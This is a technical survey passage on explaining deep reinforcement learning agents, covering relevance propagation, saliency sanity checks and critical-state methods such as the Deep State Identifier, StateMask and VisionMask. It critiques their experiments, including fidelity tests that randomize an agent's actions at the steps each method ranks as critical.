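Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule. If $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, then neuron $i$ receives the relevance

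$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The shares from each neuron add up to its relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. They receive 6, 2 and −4. If the last contribution were −3.9, the sum of the contributions, which is the denominator, would fall from 2 to 0.1, and the shares would be 120, 40 and −156. To avoid such jumps, researchers often divide the relevance among the positive contributions only, which in both cases gives 3, 1 and 0. However, the map then no longer shows anything that counted against the action.

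The original rules do not say what to do with attention, where the network multiplies two things that both depend on the input. Chefer and colleagues proposed a solution in 2021 that builds on rollout. For each attention head, they multiply the relevance $R$ of every weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, keep the positive values and average over the heads:

$$\bar A = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot R)^+\big]$$

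They then multiply the matrices of all the layers, as in rollout. Different outputs now give different maps, and a weight that doesn't affect the output no longer contributes to the map. But the method still traces information only from token to token, so the map shows patches instead of pixels, and discarding the negative values again hides evidence against the chosen output.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) carries relevance through the attention layer itself. Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, the method gives half of the product's relevance to each, and it has a separate rule for the softmax. In the attention sink example, the background's value is close to zero, so almost no relevance passes through it. The equal split is a convention, and no fact about the network makes it right or wrong. Both groups tested their methods mainly on image classifiers and language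 models, so it is unclear how well the methods work on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### Checking that a map depends on the network

A map can look sharp mostly because of the input image. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for this. One replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and the other trains the network on randomly assigned labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. In their experiments on image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, stayed much the same when the upper layers were random. They looked like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no training.

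The same reasoning applies to attention agents without running an experiment. Pham and Cangelosi's extractor computes the mask before the overlapping layers and the layers that choose the action. If all of those later layers had random weights, the agent would play at random, but the mask for any given frame would be identical. Tang and colleagues' agent would likewise select the same patches from a frame if its LSTM were random. In Mott and colleagues' agent, the queries come from the LSTM, so the maps would change.

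The masks correctly show what the front of the network passes on, but not how the rest of the network uses it. Rollout similarly leaves out the final layers that turn a token into an action.

The checks are also easy to pass. A map of random noise that changed with every parameter would pass both, and neither tests whether a map is in the right place.

### Adding up relevance by object

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaces the judgment by eye with a number for each object. The agents in the study have no attention mechanism, and "attention" there means relevance from layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers trace relevance from the output to the neurons of the last hidden layer, keep the set $S$ of neurons that accounts for 90% of it, and trace each of those neurons back to the pixels. The score of an object $o$ is

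$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 frames, $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron. The frames stay the same throughout training, so any change in the scores must come from the network's parameters. This guards against part of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues identified, because an edge detector would give the same scores at every stage.

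In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and the related method QR-DQN had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the reward of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell almost to zero, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the wall and the score display, which had little relevance, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

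Atrey and colleagues found that most claims based on saliency maps lacked this kind of experiment, and here the scores predicted the outcome. A second test used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. Some of the trained agents' relevance still fell on that ball, and they still sometimes played it. The main findings also held when the researchers replaced relevance propagation with gradients or blurring.

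The size of a single score is harder to interpret. From the first layer to the pixels, the study divides relevance in proportion to the squared filter weights, whatever the pixels contain. If the window is 8 by 8 pixels, as in DQN, and the squared weights are roughly equal, a ball that covers 2 pixels receives only about 3% of the relevance of each window that contains it, and the background around it receives the rest. When a window lies entirely within the bricks, they receive all of its relevance. A score of 60% for the bricks therefore doesn't mean that they matter more than the ball. The study relies on comparisons between agents on the same frames, which largely avoid this problem.

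The method also requires someone to label the objects beforehand, and it can't represent relations such as the distance between the ball and the paddle.

Total relevance matches the network's output, so unlike the sum of softmax weights, it can differ from frame to frame. In a DQN agent, that output is the estimated future reward for an action. Ranking frames by total relevance would therefore select those with high estimated reward, including frames where the agent's next move makes no difference.

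## Corrections in time: masks learned over the frames themselves

Attention over time usually weights vectors that a network has already computed, and those vectors can contain information from other time steps. The Deep State Identifier, a method by Liu and colleagues, instead weights the frames themselves. Multiplying every pixel of frame 40 by zero before any network processes the episode prevents that frame from affecting the result, so the weight at position 40 refers only to frame 40.

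### A predictor and a detector

The Deep State Identifier consists of two networks. The return predictor $G$ takes the video $s$ of an episode and estimates the return $y$. The critical state detector $D$ takes the same video and outputs a value $m^{(t)}$ between 0 and 1 for each frame. These values form a mask, which multiplies the frames:

$$(s \circ D(s))^{(t)} = m^{(t)} s^{(t)}$$

Neither network receives the agent's actions or parameters. Each mask value comes from a sigmoid, so the values don't have to add up to one, as softmax weights do. They therefore don't shrink just because an episode is long, and an episode can have many critical frames or none.

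In most of the experiments, both networks contain an LSTM that reads the episode forwards and backwards. The mask value for frame 40 can therefore depend on how the episode ends, but it multiplies only frame 40.

Nobody labels the critical frames for training, so the detector has to learn from the predictor. Liu and colleagues train it with three losses. With $L_G$ for the predictor's error, the losses for one episode are

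$$L_{\text{imp}} = L_G\big(G(s \circ D(s)),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{com}} = \lVert D(s) \rVert_1, \qquad L_{\text{rev}} = -L_G\big(G(s \circ (1 - D(s))),\, y\big)$$

and the detector minimizes $\lambda_s L_{\text{imp}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{com}} + \lambda_v L_{\text{rev}}$.

The importance preservation loss, $L_{\text{imp}}$, requires the kept frames to be enough to predict the return. A mask that keeps every frame satisfies it, so the compactness loss, $L_{\text{com}}$, penalizes the sum of the mask values. With only these two losses, the detector could drop a critical frame whenever the return can also be predicted from another frame. The reverse loss, $L_{\text{rev}}$, prevents this by running the predictor on the removed frames and penalizing the detector if the return can still be predicted.

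Suppose a successful episode has five frames. The agent picks up a key in frame 2, opens a locked door in frame 4 and walks during the other three frames. For a win-or-lose result, the predictor's error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the true result. The table compares three masks, with invented probabilities of success and weights of 1, 0.1 and 2.

| Frames kept | $p$ from kept frames | $p$ from removed frames | $L_{\text{imp}}$ | $L_{\text{com}}$ | $L_{\text{rev}}$ | Weighted total |
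|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5 | −0.69 | −0.84 |
| Frame 4 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Frames 2 and 4 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 2 | −0.60 | −0.93 |

With all three losses, the mask that keeps the key and the door has the lowest total. Without the reverse loss, the totals are 0.55, 0.21 and 0.26, so the detector would keep only the door. Without the compactness loss, it would keep all five frames.

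The reverse loss is flawed in this form because it is lowest when the removed frames make the predictor confidently wrong, rather than when they give it no information. If the frames a mask removed lowered the predicted probability of success to 0.05, the reverse loss would be −3.0, which would outweigh everything else in the table. The pseudo-code in the appendix avoids this by training the predictor's output on the removed frames towards 0.5, the value of an uninformed guess. Liu and colleagues don't mention that this differs from the published formula.

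### Agreement with human labels

Liu and colleagues first tested the method in Grid World, where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the states immediately before or after picking up a key or opening a door as critical. To measure how well the states marked by the method matched these labels, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of marked states that are critical with the share of critical states that are marked.

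With all three losses, F1 was 80.28%, compared with 68.98% for the importance preservation loss alone. The lower figure is less of an achievement than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues report that this version marks every state. A detector that marks everything has an F1 of

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

where $p$ is the share of states labelled critical. If they pooled the states in the usual way, 68.98% implies that about 53% of the states were labelled critical. So a method that can't tell any two states apart already scores 69%, and the complete method adds about 11 points.

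The choice of weights accounts for some of this variation. Liu and colleagues used $\lambda_v = 2$, but F1 was 83.78% at 2.5 and 77.04% at 1.75. Removing the compactness loss gave 76.09%, only about one point lower than at 1.75.

The predictor's accuracy is a better argument for the reverse loss. Without an LSTM, and trained with only the other two losses, the predictor was right for 87.71% of episodes from the kept frames and 89.28% from the removed ones, so the mask had not separated useful frames from the rest. With an LSTM and all three losses, accuracy was 98.44% from the kept frames and 55.58% from the removed ones. Half of the test episodes were successes, so 55.58% is close to chance.

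The average mask values for different kinds of state, in percent, show what the detector responds to:

| State | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 49.59 | 56.58 |
| Before or after opening an unlocked door | 67.13 | 80.65 |
| Before or after trying or opening the locked door | 50.81 | 87.55 |

States around picking up the key averaged 78.35. Liu and colleagues conclude from the 13.5-point difference for unlocked doors that the detector captures how states depend on each other, since a door is little use to an agent without the key. But the values for ordinary states also rise by 7 points once the agent has the key, so about half of the difference may not be specific to doors.

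It is also doubtful that opening a door without the key is less critical. In the paper's example, the agent has to open an unlocked door to reach the key, so success depends on that step as much as on the later ones. Judging by the training data, the detector may instead be ranking states by how well they predict the result. According to the appendix, the successful episodes come from an optimal policy, and additional episodes come from one that explores at random. A random explorer often opens doors but probably seldom with the key, so a frame that shows the agent with the key is better evidence of success.

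These values also bring back the threshold problem in a milder form. Ordinary states average about 54%, so a threshold of 0.5 would mark many of them. A mask value of 0.5 only halves a frame's brightness, which may leave everything in it readable.

### The attack on Pong

More complex games have no labels, so Liu and colleagues used the attack from the *EDGE* paper, which replaces the agent's actions with random ones at the 30 highest-ranked steps. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 77.67 points when they trained the detector on games played by one policy, and by 85.90 points when they used several policies. They compared these results with drops of 65.47 points for EDGE and 25.27 for attention, both taken from the *EDGE* paper.

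Another of their experiments suggests that the copied figures aren't comparable with their own. When they chose the 30 frames at random, the win rate fell by 54.88 points, more than twice the copied figure for attention. Either the steps chosen using attention mattered far less than random ones, or the two attacks differ. Liu and colleagues describe perturbing the action "whenever the agent reaches those states", which could mean that they chose the steps separately for each game, whereas Guo and colleagues used the same 30 step numbers in every game.

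The single-policy detector has an advantage of about 23 points over random frames in the same setup. It is weaker when the attack targets an agent whose games the detector has not seen. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Agent under attack | 30 random frames | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training data | −54.88 | −77.67 | −85.90 |
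| Different random seed | −63.32 | −30.67 | −85.45 |
| Different length of training | −50.23 | −30.57 | −83.72 |
| Different network size | −49.85 | −39.55 | −76.50 |

(The published version omits the first minus sign.)

On all three unseen agents, the single-policy detector did worse than random. Liu and colleagues suggest that each policy visits its own range of states, so a detector trained on one doesn't carry over to another. This explains why the detector would lose its advantage, but not why it would do worse than random. Perhaps it marks long runs of neighbouring frames. If such a run misses the decisive moment, the whole attack fails, whereas random frames are spread over the game, so some usually fall when the ball is near the paddle.

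Training on several policies solved the problem in Pong. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about methods that learn from recordings, including AIRS. Their fidelity depends heavily on the quality of the recorded episodes, and they are poor at judging states that the recordings don't contain.

Even if the Deep State Identifier beat the attention baseline in a fair comparison, that would not show that aligning the weights with the frames caused the improvement. The Deep State Identifier also uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax, produces its weights with a separate network, and adds the reverse loss. Liu and colleagues did not try isolating the effect of alignment by keeping the detector and its losses but having the mask multiply the predictor's hidden states instead of the frames.

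The two humanoid games have no image cells to misplace, so their results are a hint that spatial mismatch, at least, is not the main issue. The same attack lowered the win rate by 45.10 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 48.03 in Kick-And-Defend. The figures for attention were 33.93 and 41.20, though these are also copied.

### Faster learning in Seaquest

Liu and colleagues also used the detector to train a new agent. When DQN learns the value of an action, it can add up the rewards of the next $n$ steps and estimate the rest:

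$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r^{(t+k)} + \gamma^n \max_a Q\big(s^{(t+n)}, a\big)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Normally $n$ is fixed. They set it to the distance from the current state to the most critical state within the next five steps. After 5 million steps of training in Seaquest, the average return was 4,147.25, compared with 1,987.00 for an agent with $n$ fixed at 5.

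Most of that gain doesn't require critical states. Choosing $n$ at random between 1 and 5 gave 3,250.25, and searching for the best fixed $n$ gave 3,936.50. The detector beat the best fixed $n$ by about 211 points, while the standard deviations are 378 and 459.

The comparison also leaves out the detector's training data, which came to roughly 21 million steps on top of the new agent's 5 million. Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 8,000 recorded episodes, averaging about 2,652 steps each, from agents that could already play. They call these results preliminary, which seems right.

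### An explanation of the predictor

The predictor learns from complete videos, but the detector's training depends on the predictor's output for videos with blank or dimmed frames scattered through them, which no episode could produce. Liu and colleagues expect neural networks to generalize well enough to handle such videos. In Pong, they varied the length of the training episodes and padded them with zeros, so the predictor was trained on some blank frames, but not on videos with gaps throughout.

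High accuracy on masked videos is not conclusive, because the detector learns to choose masks that make the predictor correct. If a certain pattern of blank frames happened to make the predictor output "win", the detector could learn to produce that pattern for games the agent won. Also training the predictor on randomly masked videos would reduce this risk.

Redundancy between neighbouring frames causes another difficulty. If frames 119 and 121 both show the ball about to reach the paddle, removing frame 120 barely worsens the prediction. The compactness loss favours keeping one of the three, while the reverse loss favours keeping them all, so the number of frames marked around a decisive moment depends partly on $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_v$.

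Even a perfect mask would explain the predictor, but not necessarily the agent. The losses reward the detector for keeping frames that reveal the result, even if nothing in them caused it. The mask value at position 120 is certain to belong to frame 120, but the agent's action at step 120 may not have affected the return. Of these experiments, only the attacks with random actions directly test whether actions affected the return, so their baselines are especially important.

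### StateMask: randomizing actions instead of blanking frames

StateMask, by Cheng and colleagues, avoids both the recordings and the predictor. It trains a second network, the mask network, while the agent plays. At each step, the mask network receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If $a_t$ is the action that the agent chose and $a^e_t$ is the mask network's output, the action carried out is

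$$a_t \odot a^e_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } a^e_t = 0 \\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if } a^e_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

With $\bar\pi$ for the original agent, $\pi$ for the agent with some actions randomized and $\eta$ for the expected return, the objective is

$$\min\, |\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|$$

A step is critical to the extent that the mask network leaves the agent's action unchanged. The network's output at step $t$ controls the action at step $t$, so this method is also aligned in time, and it measures the effect of the action.

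Randomizing no actions would make the difference zero, so Cheng and colleagues add a small reward for randomizing. But they set the weight of this reward to zero in five of their ten games. In those games, nothing in the objective favours randomizing, and the ranking presumably depends on where training starts and when it stops. They report, though, that fidelity scores changed little in the two games where they varied this weight.

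A simple way to minimize the difference would be to raise the masked agent's return when it is too low and lower it when it is too high, but this could swing back and forth for ever. Cheng and colleagues instead aim for updates that satisfy

$$\eta_{\text{old}} \le \eta_{\text{new}} \le 2\eta(\bar\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}}$$

If the original agent's return is 0.9 and the masked agent's is 0.7, for example, the masked agent's return after the update must lie between 0.7 and 1.1, so it can overshoot 0.9 but can't end up further from it than before. The proof applies to an exact version of the update and the software uses approximations, but the difference still shrank steadily in the experiments. At the end of training, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5.17% on average over the ten games and by 14.98% in the worst case, the card game DouDizhu.

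In Pong, the mask network left the agent's actions unchanged when the ball was approaching its paddle and randomized them when the ball was moving towards the opponent, as one would expect.

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two rankings based on the agent's estimates. Value-max ranks states by estimated future reward, and LazyMDP ranks them by how much better the best action is than the average one. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate changed when they randomized the actions at 10% or 30% of the steps.

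| Game | Best other method, 10% | StateMask, 10% | Best other method, 30% | StateMask, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.04 | −84.90 | −71.07 | −86.90 |
| Breakthrough | −18.90 | −88.73 | −42.67 | −98.33 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −28.87 | −35.93 | −61.93 | −61.93 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −28.33 | −28.37 | −74.30 | −74.10 |
| Connect 4 | −33.33 | −35.37 | −82.70 | −85.50 |
| DouDizhu | −25.20 | −29.94 | −32.67 | −34.54 |
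| StarCraft II | −77.33 | −83.00 | −97.00 | −97.00 |

StateMask has a large lead in Pong and in Breakthrough, a board game. In the other five games, its lead is about 7 points or less at 10% and almost disappears at 30%. The best other method varies from game to game, so StateMask's consistency is an advantage. But StateMask isn't compared with an attack on random steps, and Liu and colleagues' Pong results show how much damage random steps can do.

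The test also favors StateMask, which learns where random actions are harmless, because the test itself uses random actions. This is not a serious objection, since the test is meant to measure the effect of the action. But the test can't show whether StateMask would find the steps where a particular better action would have helped.

Repairing agents is closer to that question, and the gains were small. Cheng and colleagues continued training each agent from the start of its critical steps. In Pong, the win rate rose by 1.87 points with StateMask and 1.13 with EDGE. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, it rose by 2.42 and 0.07 points, respectively.

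The StateMask paper also reports a study in which 41 people watched videos from Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps highlighted by different methods. StateMask's highlights best matched the intuition of 71% of participants when the agent was nearly optimal, and of 59% when it was not. This is evidence that the highlights are plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to how the agent makes decisions.

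StateMask can miss important actions when their effects cancel out, a weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent's action at step 60 is a mistake that lowers its chance of winning by 0.2 compared with a random action, while its action at step 90 raises the chance by 0.2. Randomizing both leaves the expected return unchanged, so the mask network may treat both as unimportant, even though someone investigating a lost game would want to find step 60 in particular.

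The method also needs a simulator, because it takes thousands of random actions, which would be unacceptable in a real car or hospital. The Deep State Identifier needs only videos, so in some settings it is the only one of the two that can be used.

### Methods since StateMask

*RICE* (2024) uses a modified StateMask to improve agents whose training has stalled. It starts some training episodes from critical states and the rest from the usual starting states, so that the agent explores more widely from the critical states without forgetting how to reach them.

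*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which traces an agent's behaviour to the data it learned from, objects that StateMask and RICE rely on the agent already playing fairly well. The objection is partly right, because if an agent plays no better than chance, replacing its actions with random ones changes nothing, so no step would count as critical. But the method doesn't need an expert agent. Cheng and colleagues tested it on weaker agents in four games, three of them halfway through training, and it still had the highest fidelity scores.

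MAGIC-MASK, Maliha and Hougen's extension to several agents, achieved final rewards 14–15% higher than StateMask in DouDizhu and a driving task. Its "fidelity between agents" measures how similarly the agents behave when they share the same critical states. This differs from faithfulness, since agents can agree on the wrong states. Maliha and Hougen also count smaller losses of reward under perturbation among the method's strengths. A small loss may show that the agents are robust, but it counts against the explanation, because Maliha and Hougen say elsewhere that it suggests the perturbed states were not very important.

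Other recent work addresses slightly different problems. Saulières describes HXP, a method that finds the actions in a sequence that mattered most for a condition that holds at the end. The user chooses the condition, so it can be something other than the return. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) ranks whole episodes and leaves the search for critical states within an episode to future work.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method's scores with a known answer in a task with a key and a door, a check the mask methods lack. The method, RICL, uses a language model to assign credit to individual steps. The researchers define a critical state as one where changing the policy improves performance most, which they can calculate using a policy known to be correct. Over 1,000 episodes, the correct scores had two peaks, and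 RICL's peaks were in the same places. One state was critical only because the starting policy handled it badly, so the right answer depends on the agent as well as the task. Human labels like those in Grid World can't capture this because they are the same for every agent.

### Masks over pixels

The same idea works within a frame, where a network can learn a mask over the pixels that the agent receives. In VisionMask, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), leave the trained agent unchanged and train a separate network to produce one mask $m_i$ for each possible action $i$. They fill in the removed pixels with a reference image $r$, usually the game's background:

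$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

The losses resemble those of the Deep State Identifier. The pixels kept by the chosen action's mask should make the agent choose that action again, and the pixels kept by the masks for other actions should not. The removed pixels should leave the agent with no preference among its actions, and each mask should cover only a small area.

A segmentation network like the one used here may compute its mask on a coarse grid and enlarge it. But it enlarges the mask before the mask multiplies the pixels, so if this shifted a patch away from the ball, the agent would no longer see the ball and the loss would rise. Training therefore corrects position errors that would remain in an attention map drawn afterwards.

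In six environments, VisionMask reproduced the agent's action from the masked frame more often than five other methods, including in 99.6% of frames in Seaquest and 87.8% in the shooting game VizDoom. VisionMask was largely trained to do this, so a separate test is more informative. Zuo and colleagues also measured the effect of removing important pixels. VisionMask did best in five environments, but in Super Mario Bros. it scored 20.4% against 18.9% for RISE, an older method (lower is better).

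A high score could still be misleading, because the mask network receives the whole frame and learns from the agent's reactions. It could learn that a certain patch reliably triggers a jump and keep that patch, even if the agent jumped for another reason in the original frame. VisionMask also explains only single actions and does not rank time steps.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, object to matching actions at all. An agent that steers left by 0.12 or by 0.15 avoids the same car and gets the same reward, so a mask that has to reproduce the exact number may keep irrelevant details. Their method, RL-in-RL, looks for a mask that preserves the reward. If $R$ is the reward function, $\pi$ the agent and $m$ the mask, it maximizes

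$$-\big(R(s, \pi(s)) - R(s, \pi(s \odot m))\big)^2 - \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method favours a small mask. The game doesn't reveal how the reward would respond to a slightly different action, so gradients can't pass through it. Yang and colleagues therefore train the mask itself by reinforcement learning.

In a driving simulator, masks learned by matching actions covered all three lines on the road, while RL-in-RL mostly kept only the white line on the right. Yang and colleagues removed the lines one at a time. The agent drove about as well without the yellow middle line and slightly worse without the left line, but its return fell sharply without the right line. This is good evidence that RL-in-RL found what the agent needs to earn its reward.

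They slightly overstate their case in concluding that attention to the yellow line is redundant. In their own measurements, the agent's actions were harder to reproduce from masked frames when the yellow line was missing and easier when they added two more. The line seems to affect how the agent steers, though not enough to change the reward, so it belongs in an explanation of the agent's actions but not of the reward.

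They also retrained the agent on a road without a yellow line and found that action matching still marked the line. They take this as proof that the mark is wrong, since the agent can't have learned to use the line. But an agent that has never seen a yellow line hasn't learned to ignore one either, so the line may well have changed its steering.

Matching the reward of a single step works in the simulator because the agent receives a reward for its speed and position at every step. In most Atari frames the reward is zero whatever the agent does, so almost any mask would preserve it. Yang and colleagues also describe a version that matches the total reward over the next $K$ steps. In the simulator, with $K = 10$, its masks covered the same lines but further ahead. If $K$ extends to the end of the episode, the mask must preserve the return, so it shows which pixels of one frame affect the result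 of the whole game.
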